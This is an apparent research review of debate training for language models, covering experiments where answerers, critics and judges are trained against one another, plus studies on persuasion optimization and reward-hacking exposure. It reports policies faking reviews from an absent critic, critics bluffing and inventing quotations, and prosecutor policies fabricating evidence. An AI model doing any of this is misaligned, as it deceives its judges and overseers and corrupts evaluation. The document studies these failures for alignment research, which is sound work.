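Another test gave the players instructions that conflicted with the purpose of the training. The answerer's prompt told it to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. In some runs, the critic's prompt told it to cause the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The judge's instructions and the rewards stayed the same.

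Accuracy began far lower, as expected for a policy told to answer incorrectly, but rose to about the same peak as in the corresponding runs with ordinary prompts. The reward didn't depend on following the instruction, and correct solutions were more likely than wrong ones to win votes, so the policy learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem.

This recovery also occurred with the judge alone, so it isn't a benefit of debate itself. As before, the critic raised peak accuracy and made the verdicts steadier. With the weakened judge and no critic, the answerer learned to disregard the prompt over roughly the first 20% of training, then learned to fool the judge. When both players had misleading prompts, peak accuracy was again close to that of ordinary debate, even though the critic kept inventing faults and the judge kept accepting them.

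Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because prompting a model to mislead leaves its weights unchanged. A policy that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct, and they leave that case to later work.

### Simpler changes that failed

Adding a second player makes training slower and more complicated. A simpler change to the judging might work as well, and Kenton and colleagues tried two.

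In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. This was meant to make a wrong solution easier to recognise by showing it beside a correct one. The policy learned to fool this judge faster than one that read a single solution at a time. The run used seven votes instead of eight to match the total number of judgements, but it was preliminary and had no separate validation set. Judging in pairs also failed to stop reward hacking in experiments by Liu and colleagues. The judge's preference between two solutions can rest on something other than correctness.

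In the second, the answerer had to write its solution as numbered, length-limited steps so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster, so making solutions easier to check didn't help without a critic to point out the faulty step. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took up capacity that the answerer needed for mathematics.

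Debates that allowed a draw, or that used a frozen critic, did no better than the judge alone in preliminary runs.

### How firm the evidence is

The most serious doubt is that debate may only have delayed some of the reward hacking it appeared to prevent, because the answerer learned more slowly than in the judge-only runs. Debate was unstable at the learning rate used in those runs, so Kenton and colleagues cut the rate to a quarter. Only about half of each batch trained the answerer, which slowed its learning further. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them shows what the lower rate would do by itself.

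Some of the results are hard to explain by delay alone. Accuracy peaked higher with debate than in the judge-only runs. If debate only slowed training, the peaks should have been about the same height, though a lower learning rate can raise a peak somewhat by making the updates less erratic. The players had also stopped improving well before the end of the run, which suggests that training had settled. With the weakened judge, verdicts were steadier in debates with a rebuttal than in debates with only a critique. That difference may also reflect delay, because adding a rebuttal further reduces the share of training that goes to the opening solution. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate, continued for several times as many steps, would better test whether delay explains the results.

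The two-point gain in peak accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats every answer as an independent trial. In fact, the policy answered each problem several times and tends to get a hard problem wrong every time. If there were eight answers per problem with a correlation of 0.5, the true uncertainty would be about 2.1 times as large as the calculation assumes, and the probability would drop to about 92%.

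The "45% of the gap" figure is even less certain, because it divides one small difference by another. Only one run used ground truth. The critic recovered 66% of the gap if that run's true peak was 0.7585, the lower end of the interval, and 34% if it was 0.7875, equally far above the estimate. Reward on the training problems began to fall around 40% of the way through that run. Validation accuracy had already levelled off by then, but another run might have reached a higher peak.

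The debate result pools four runs, three with different word limits and one with a different prompt for the critic. Kenton and colleagues report that these runs behaved alike and varied about as much as the three judge-only runs, so the pooling probably doesn't distort the average, but no version of debate was run more than once. Choosing each run's peak by its best few steps on the validation data also introduces a bias. A run that stays near its best accuracy for longer has more chances of a lucky stretch, which would slightly favour debate.

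These statistical points don't much affect the most useful finding. The decline under the judge alone appeared in all three seeds, and Kenton and colleagues say that a single policy learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried. The bigger limitation is that every result comes from competition mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and the judge can sometimes work it out. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a gold judge, but some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained learned to fool their gold judge.

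### Better answers despite worse verdicts

A similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a different outcome. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder problems from MATH, a public set of competition questions. One version of the debate had a single critique, and another added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

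The answerer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in all of these runs. Both forms of debate produced higher final accuracy than training with the judge alone and lower final accuracy than training with ground truth, the same order as in the DeepMind experiment. In the longer debate, however, the share of the judge's verdicts that were correct dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, even as the answerer's accuracy continued to rise. The drop occurred mainly because the critic had learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge began to reject correct answers.

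| | DeepMind experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Measure of the verdicts | MCC | Share of verdicts that are correct |
| Accuracy compared with judge alone | Higher | Higher |
| Verdicts during debate training | Stable for much longer than with the judge alone | Worse |

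The Qwen result comes from one random seed. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only prompt, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, all the methods had similar accuracy curves, because that judge was almost always right to begin with.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome partly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from the policy learning to fit its solutions within that limit. That could explain why accuracy rose in every run, but not why debate did better than the judge alone while its verdicts were getting worse.

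The difference $a-f$, between the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, offers an explanation. The numbers below are invented, with the answerer's accuracy held at 70%:

| Situation | $a$ | $f$ | Correct verdicts | $a-f$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, after the policy learns to persuade | 0.95 | 0.75 | 74% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Opposing critic, early in training | 0.85 | 0.35 | 79% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
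| Opposing critic, after it learns to get correct answers rejected | 0.40 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the judge is right barely more than half the time, far less often than the judge alone. But a correct answer is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one, and being correct adds 0.30 to the expected reward instead of 0.20, so the policy has a stronger incentive to be correct even though the judge makes more mistakes. The table also shows why the two experiments are hard to compare. Between the first and last rows, the share of correct verdicts falls by 19 points while MCC hardly changes, so teams that each measured only one of them could reach different conclusions about the same judge.

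A theoretical result supports this reading. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the share of wrong answers to a prompt, $w$, changes under GRPO when the reward contains errors. In the notation used here, their equation is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-f}{\sqrt{R(1-R)}}\;w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed and $R$ is the average reward. Everything on the right except $a-f$ and the minus sign is positive as long as the policy gives some correct and some wrong answers. If $a$ is greater than $f$, wrong answers become rarer. If the two are equal there is no systematic change, and if $f$ is greater, wrong answers take over. The size of $a-f$ affects mainly how long this takes. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and corrupting its rewards at fixed rates. Accuracy rose when $a-f$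 was positive and fell when it was negative.

A critic that causes many false rejections can thus slow learning without reversing it. In preliminary DeepMind runs with no limit on critique length, however, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, $a$ and $f$ both approach zero, and so does their difference, but that alone would only stall learning. The collapse therefore suggests that the judge had begun to favour some wrong answers over correct ones.

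### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

The equation assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. This isn't true in reward hacking, so the average can be misleading. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of ordinary wrong answers, and 97% of wrong answers that use a certain trick. At first, 60% of all answers are correct and only 1% use the trick. The overall $f$ is about 0.22, so $a-f$ is large, at about 0.68.

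Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection because a kind of answer spreads when its reward is above average. In this example, correct answers spread at first, replacing ordinary wrong ones, and accuracy rises. Answers that use the trick get slightly more reward than correct ones, so they spread too. Once most of the remaining wrong answers use the trick, $f$ is close to 0.97, $a-f$ has turned negative, and accuracy falls. Kenton and colleagues saw this rise and fall with the judge alone.

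To prevent the fall in accuracy, a critic has to make the judge accept the trick less often than correct answers. A precise critic might reduce the trick's acceptance rate to 40% while correct answers stay near 90%. A crude critic might reduce the trick's rate to 20% and that of correct answers to 40%. Correct answers still receive the highest average reward in both cases, so accuracy can keep rising, though more slowly with the crude critic. This may have happened in the Qwen experiment, but nobody has measured acceptance rates for separate kinds of wrong answers there.

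Experiments with artificial errors show how much the pattern matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, using unit tests as the reward and deliberately reversing some of the results. In one version they occasionally reversed every result in a whole group of answers to the same problem. With probability $q$ of a reversal, the average advantage becomes

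$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2q)\,A$$

where $A$ is the advantage without errors. At $q = 0.2$, 60% of the original push remains and it still points the right way. The trained model came within one percentage point of the error-free result at the rates they tested up to 20%, though the uncertainty allows for a larger loss. When they instead reversed results for single answers or single tests at a rate of 10%, final scores were about two to three points lower than with whole-group reversals at the same rate. Most of these comparisons used only one or two seeds.

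Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the real tests and 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The two models differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

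Plesner and colleagues modeled random errors, which a policy can't learn to cause because they change each time it encounters a problem. They did not model a judge's consistent blind spots. Their results suggest that occasional, unpredictable false rejections from a noisy critic do limited harm. A critic that reliably leads the judge to reject one kind of correct answer could do much more harm, because the policy would learn to stop giving that kind of answer.

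### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the prover-estimator protocol to handle arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, by having a prover bet against an estimator's probabilities. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models to play it, using questions about the stories in QuALITY. An outside model, such as gpt-5-mini, checked the last subclaim in each chain several times and decided by majority vote whether it was true.

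The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, but had separate weights. The estimator trained at every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its predicted probability and the outcome. Always guessing 0.5 scores 0.25, and perfect predictions score 0. The prover trained every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without improving steadily, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far it had moved, was almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the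 claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't automatically give models something they can learn by gradual updates. In this protocol, a prover has nothing to gain by betting against a well-calibrated estimator, so a reward of zero is not in itself a failure. This estimator, however, was poorly calibrated. Under the reward in the original theory, a prover that knew whether a subclaim was true could gain about 0.5 by betting against an estimate of 0.5, but the prover didn't learn to do this.

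Guan and Hou also describe the failure as structural and say that the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their measurements don't support so broad a claim. A prover that exploited the estimator should have earned more reward, and one that had found any new strategy should have moved away from its starting model, but this prover did neither. The smallest model's prover had only about 20 rounds of training, since it was updated at every fifth of 100 iterations, and it was trained on rewards that Guan and Hou describe as noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

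The debates were also short, and none of the tests contained deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol can handle them. It does show that a player has to be competent before the incentives can work. When training began, the DeepMind policy could already solve about two-thirds of its problems and write a relevant critique, so the reward had some good attempts to reinforce. Guan and Hou propose starting with claims that a program can check and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, before the two players learn together.

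## How the policy responds: better answers, pre-emption and persuasion

Rising accuracy shows that a policy's answers have improved, but not how much of its reward comes from that improvement. A policy trained against a critic can also gain reward through pre-emption, which means writing an answer so that the later critique fails. Pre-emption is useful when it makes a correct answer easier to check, but it can also do harm by making a wrong answer harder to attack.

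### Four ways to survive a critique

The best response to expected criticism is to correct the answer. In one transcript that Kenton and colleagues published from their competition-mathematics runs, the problem asks for the smallest whole number for which the number itself, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root all differ after rounding down. Early in training, an answerer instructed to mislead the judge tried one approach, found that it gave no solution, and wrote 1024 anyway. A critic could refute this in one line, because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. The reliable way to avoid that criticism is to give the correct answer, 4096.

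An answerer can also make a correct answer easier to check. In another problem, $y$ is three-quarters of $x$, and $x^y = y^x$. The answerer used logarithms and some calculus to find $x = (4/3)^4$ and $y = (4/3)^3$, then substituted both numbers into the equation to show that the two sides match. A judge that can't follow the calculus can still check the substitution. The prompt had asked for reasoning that a less capable judge could follow, so this transcript doesn't show that the answerer learned to do this in training.

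A third response is to present a wrong answer as though it had already survived criticism. One problem concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile, to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The answerer assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first. Only the choice of which earlier letters remain would then matter, which gives $2^7 = 128$. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, so the correct total is

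$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After its calculation, the answerer wrote a numbered review in the name of the critic, whom the experiment calls Bob, although no critic took part in this run. The review ended, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The answerer then added approving comments from an imaginary judge and a prediction of an "Easy win". The real judge repeated the argument but put letter 9 last, where the answer had put it first, and accepted 128.

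The fourth response is to move errors to parts of the answer that the critic doesn't check. In the letters answer, the arithmetic is correct but an assumption about the story is wrong. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, critics often accepted the answerer's reading of a problem and checked only what followed from it. Training against such a critic would punish arithmetic slips more than misreadings, so misreadings would make up a growing share of the remaining errors. The policy wouldn't need to plan this, because answers with misreadings would keep earning reward.

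All four responses raise the reward, so distinguishing them requires other measurements. In the table, an unseen critic or judge is one not used in training.

| Response | Accuracy against ground truth | Unseen critic | Unseen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the answer | Rises | Finds fewer real faults | Accepts more answers |
| Makes a correct answer easier to check | Stays level | Raises fewer false objections | Accepts more correct answers but no more wrong ones |
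| Makes a wrong answer look already reviewed | Stays level or falls | Still names the fault | Rejects wrong answers that the training judge accepts |
| Moves errors to parts the critic doesn't check | Stays level, or rises less than the reward | Finds faults that the training critic misses | Accepts the errors too, unless it checks those parts itself |

The third row assumes that the trick doesn't also work on the unseen judges, but the self-praising refusals described earlier fooled the training judge, the gold judge and a benchmark's judge. If an unseen judge rejects answers that the training judge accepts, something is probably wrong, but agreement between the two judges proves little without ground truth.

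### What DeepMind's answerers wrote

When Kenton and colleagues trained answerers with the judge alone, the answerers began to include invented reviews in which they impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The answerers also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed, although their instructions said that every problem had a solution. These habits were associated with high reward for wrong answers.

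The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. It repeated the answerer's steps and accepted unjustified claims. Since the judge's weights were frozen, the answers must have led it to check less. This is a form of persuasion that wouldn't show up in a count of wrong verdicts.

The wording of the prompts probably influenced which trick the policy found. The published solution prompt warns the answerer that Bob will look for any possible error. When the judge works alone, its prompt says that Bob is absent but stands to win if the answer is wrong. The policy could therefore impersonate a reviewer named in both prompts, with no real Bob there to contradict it.

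When an opposing critic took part, answers late in training did not show the same behaviour. One likely reason is that a real critique comes straight after the answer, so a genuine objection follows any invented review that finds no flaws. But Kenton and colleagues did not establish the cause. They give no count of impersonations for the debate runs and say they don't fully understand which hacking behaviours debate prevents.

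Answerers kept some of their other habits, still taking shortcuts and occasionally declaring a problem flawed. In a debate 65% of the way through training, the answerer had to minimise the product of two quantities that add up to 8. It found a lower limit for one of them and wrongly assumed that this limit could be reached, which gave a minimum of about 15.86 instead of the correct value of about 15.97. The critic pointed out that the limit was unreachable, and the judge rejected the answer. A missing step like this could be a simple mistake or a habit that earns reward because critics sometimes overlook it, and one transcript isn't enough to tell which.

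In the runs with the weakened judge, answerers that had a rebuttal turn learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. In the published example, the critic had only asked the judge to look closely at one calculation. The answerer accused the critic of misrepresentation and called the critique "baseless", but it also restated the calculation correctly, and its original answer was right. The judge saw the tone and the explanation together, so its vote doesn't show which one persuaded it. Having the judge vote again on many such rebuttals, with the emphasis and accusations removed, would help to separate the two effects.

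### Training answers to be checkable

The main earlier study of answers trained to be easy to check is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. Training goes round in a cycle:

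1. The verifier learns from an answer key to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again, now with the provers' new solutions among its examples.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people with limited time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. These people had no part in the training, so they were in effect unseen judges, and both clear explanation and deception carried over to them from a small verifier.

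The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct, but people found its solutions easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The numbered, length-limited steps that lowered peak accuracy in the DeepMind experiment may be a similar trade-off, although that format was a fixed rule and not something the policy learned.

The game separates useful pre-emption from harmful pre-emption by using the answer key both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions earn each prover a reward. RLAIF has no such key. If reward depended only on acceptance, the helpful and sneaky provers would have the same reward, and a single policy could learn from both kinds of accepted solution. An opposing critic is meant to compensate for the missing key by exposing the sneaky solutions. The verifier in this study is not such a critic,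 because it gives a score without identifying a fault.

### Does training teach persuasion?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward usually comes from a model of people's preferences, gives some evidence of what happens without a critic. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a standard version of RLHF made policies better at convincing people but no better at the task. The policies answered questions about the stories in QuALITY and wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems.

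Other researchers later examined the code and argued that the policy could learn little about correctness from these tasks. The training program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. This leaves $a-f$, the value of being right, close to zero. When the researchers reran the original training, each policy learned to choose the same option, A or B, almost every time. On the programming problems, the policy saw only part of the task in about 35% of cases, and its programs were limited to 384 tokens.

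The researchers next gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned very little, but it still didn't hack the reward. So the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result, and the newer model and prompts must have mattered too. The researchers reran only one of the settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

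Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often see only part of what they need. That is true of some evaluation, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Training can teach persuasion when the evaluator can't check the answer. The study doesn't establish that the same thing happens when the judge has everything it needs, as it usually does in RLAIF.

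A more recent experiment made persuasion the whole objective. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The policy acted as prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another language model, acting as juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a claim with no basis in the list counted as a fabrication. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

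$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of conviction and $\mu_3$ its probability after the third turn.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained for 100 GRPO steps. With a juror whose belief began at 10%, the average gain in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The policies also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had never trained on.

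Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies to find which were associated with the largest changes in belief, controlling for the difficulty of the case and the prompt. Misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief and fabrication ranked near the top, but honest strategies such as logical argument also did well. The policy could therefore earn reward without dishonesty, but the reward didn't favor honest methods.

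The smaller policy fabricated more often when it was trained against a more sceptical juror. It fabricated something in 73% of trials after training against a juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials when the juror started at 10%. A critique also makes the judge harder to convince, but the comparison is imperfect because no opponent in these trials could point out that a claim was missing from the evidence. A critic that makes the judge more suspicious in general, without exposing particular inventions, might still increase the incentive to invent.

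Instructions describing acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced the number of unacceptable ones per trial by 6% to 14% before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning on examples free of unacceptable strategies brought the reduction to between 16% and 45%. Most of the benefit faded during reinforcement learning, although policies fine-tuned on examples from GPT-5.4-mini kept some of it. In some cases, a policy correctly listed the prohibited strategies in its reasoning, then used them in its next argument.

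Penalties had a more lasting effect. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable strategy, the number of these strategies per trial fell by more than half over 200 steps, but persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than fabrication and other distortions. The model that imposed the penalties also counted the strategies afterwards, so part of the drop could come from policies learning to phrase them in ways that it missed.

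Skill as a critic doesn't by itself make a policy an honest answerer. Wei and colleagues gave their policies extra training in recognising fabricated evidence, and the policies became almost perfect at it. They still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before, because the reward for their arguments hadn't changed. Training as a critic may do more to reduce a policy's mistakes in mathematics, since an accurate answer there usually earns more reward.

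In these trials, a conviction earned the same reward whether or not it was just, so the results may overstate how much a policy learns to persuade when the judge also rewards accuracy.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

To predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first, Lyu and colleagues calculated each trick's "exposure" before training:

$$E_k = N\,p_k\,f_k$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p_k$ is the share of answers in which the starting policy uses trick $k$, and $f_k$ is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that trick. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times the trick is rewarded in the first step.

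Researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems against seven judges. The 14 tricks for fooling the judges included a lone brace, a fake system message and an unsupported claim that the answer was correct. The original policy used such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for the policy to learn them within 300 training steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy to use the tricks at different rates before reinforcement learning.

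A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the tricks by the judge's error rate alone identified the right one in only 6 of these runs, and ranking them by how often the policy used them identified it in 2. In two further runs, the judge accepted a fake explanation 90% of the time and a boast about "advanced algorithms" 61% of the time, but the policy exploited the boast first because it was already writing boasts several times as often as fake explanations.

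Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick the policy had originally settled on, the policy settled on a different one, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. A critic that reliably catches one kind of bad answer resembles such a rule.

No critic took part in these runs, but the formula suggests how one would change the outcome. The numbers below are invented, with 256 answers per step:

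| Trick | Share of answers | Accepted without critic | Rewarded uses per step | Accepted with critic | Rewarded uses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented review | 4% | 60% | 6.1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Unstated assumption | 2% | 50% | 2.6 | 50% | 2.6 |

Without a critic, the invented review is likely to spread first. With a critic, the unstated assumption has the higher exposure, although it has not itself changed. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, so this critic might stop the invented review but leave the unstated assumption able to spread. That would be the fourth response, and the policy could reach it without modelling the critic.

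Exposure is less useful later in training. In several runs, the policy later adopted a second trick that the judge accepted more often, and in some of these runs the second trick replaced the first entirely. The tricks were also simple enough for a program to recognise, and the policy had learned them from planted examples. A larger policy could find a trick that nobody has thought of, and an audit can't calculate exposure for it.

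### Persuading the critic itself

Almost all of this evidence is about persuading the judge, verifier, juror or person who gives the verdict. None of these experiments measured whether training made a policy's answers better at misleading a critic. Invented reviews disappeared in the DeepMind debates, so a critic can stop one way of persuading the judge from earning reward, but the answerer may still have learned to steer the critic's attention.

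Misreadings of a problem could have substantial exposure from the start, without anyone planting them. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied accepted such misreadings from answerers that had never trained against those critics. A policy also misreads problems in ordinary attempts to solve them, whereas it almost never writes a lone brace by chance.

An opposing critic might not concede even when an answer has persuaded it. The DeepMind critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding lowers its reward. If an answer misled it, it would probably object to a harmless step instead of the real fault. Counting concessions would then make the critic look more resistant to persuasion than it was.

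The answerers' early gains against fixed critics in the DeepMind run don't settle the question either. The answerers were also becoming more accurate over that period, which could explain the gains. The critics were versions of the same policy, so they may have missed the same errors as the answerers.

A direct test would show two fixed critics wrong answers from early and late in training. One critic would be the one used in training, and the other would come from another model family and be one the policy had not trained against. The early and late answers should be to the same problems, because a policy that has improved gets mainly the harder ones wrong. People with the reference solutions could then count how often each critic identifies the real error. If only the training critic did worse on the late answers, the policy would have learned that critic's weaknesses. If both did worse,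 the late errors might be subtler or their presentation more misleading. Rewriting all the answers in the same plain style would help to show which.

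## When the critic misleads the judge

An opposing critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even if the answer is correct. The critic can therefore hack the reward too, by misleading the judge into rejecting correct answers.

### Why bluffing pays

Suppose the answer in a DeepMind debate is correct and would get all eight of the judge's votes if the critic conceded. The critic gets no reward for conceding, but a quibble that turns two votes against the answer earns it 0.25, even though most of the votes still favour the answer. Training therefore favours quibbling over conceding. A bluff that moves no votes earns the same as conceding, so the critic loses nothing by trying one.

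The critic's incentive to bluff grows as the answerer improves, because when an answer is correct, only a spurious critique can earn the critic more reward than conceding. At the DeepMind debates' peak accuracy of about 75%, three out of four debates are about a correct answer.

The judge in these experiments can't learn to distrust a critic that often makes false claims, as a person eventually would, because it is frozen and sees each debate separately. False claims can still reduce a critic's credibility within a single critique. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which selects among many sampled arguments instead of training the debaters, used critics with no hidden reasoning. These critics often raised several supposed flaws, concluded that they weren't flaws, and only then reached a real one, by which point the judge doubted that one too. DeepMind's critic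 could consider its objections in a hidden section and show the judge only the one it chose.

The critic also benefits from speaking after the answerer. It can fit its objection to the finished answer, whereas the answerer has to prepare for every possible objection. Debate is designed this way in theory, because the critic is supposed to search for the critique that lowers the score most. But if the judge's score also depends on tone or length, the same search will find critiques that exploit those biases.

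### Long critiques, quibbles and invented quotations

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the answerer's accuracy collapsed. They attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to find longer text more convincing. They think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

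Accuracy remained stable in the main runs, which had limits of 50 to 150 words, even though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

The critic developed two main kinds of objection. It convinced the judge by pointing out steps that the answerer had skipped or claims that the answerer hadn't justified. It also picked at the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

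In a published debate from 60% of the way through training, the critic tried to bluff the judge into rejecting a correct answer and failed. The problem asks which values of $x$ put three logarithmic expressions in geometric progression. With $y = \log_2 x$, the expressions become $y$, $1+y/2$ and $(y+2)/3$, and the answerer found that $y$ is 6 or −2, so $x$ is 64 or 1/4. It also checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check a contradiction and said that the answerer hadn't ruled out other solutions. The judge reworked the algebra and accepted the answer.

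The critic called this objection "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. It used the same phrase in another debate, where the error was real. The judge could tell the two objections apart only by doing the mathematics.

The weakened judge often couldn't do that. In debates with one critique, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the answer, falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold and capitals. Almost all its valid objections were about copying mistakes. A judge can check a quotation against the answer without doing any mathematics, so one that accepts invented quotations has probably stopped comparing the critique with the answer.

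### Asking the critic to be honest

Training led to the same adversarial, nitpicking critic under two different prompts, neither of which told it to lie. The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, asked it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. The alternative prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic could find no error, this prompt told it to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without saying that the solution was correct.

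The debaters' prompts in the Qwen experiment also included a note about seeking the truth, but the critics still learned to mislead. The team hasn't tested prompts without the note, so the note may have slowed that learning.

Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest, but only where it rewarded honesty. DeepMind's answerers learned to ignore a prompt to give wrong answers, but a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors because the judge kept believing them. An instruction to be honest is therefore unlikely to keep working unless honesty earns at least as much reward as dishonesty.

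In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues tried basing the critic's reward on reference answers. They trained only the critic, while a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote the solutions. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and progress was slow. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

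This result is discouraging for debate, because the critic could recognise correct answers but struggled to learn to make the judge agree. In the runs without word limits, it quickly learned to get answers rejected. The two kinds of run had different answerers and rewards, so the comparison is only rough. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts also requires ground truth, which is missing from the tasks that most need a judge.

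### Agreement first, condemnation last

In the Qwen experiment, critics learned to attack every answer in harsh, emotional language. They repeatedly said that answers were incomplete or fell short of a full proof, although the benchmark scores only the final answer. This language led the weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, to mark correct answers wrong more and more often.

The longer version of the debate gave the critic two turns, one before the answerer's rebuttal and one after it. The critic learned to say in its first turn that the answer appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the answerer could no longer respond.

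A stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, also became more likely to reject correct answers, but more slowly and by a smaller amount. The team blames two features of the game: the critic always gains from a rejection and gets no reward for honesty, and it always speaks last. The team expects similar behaviour with other models and tasks. DeepMind's debates with one critique also have both features.

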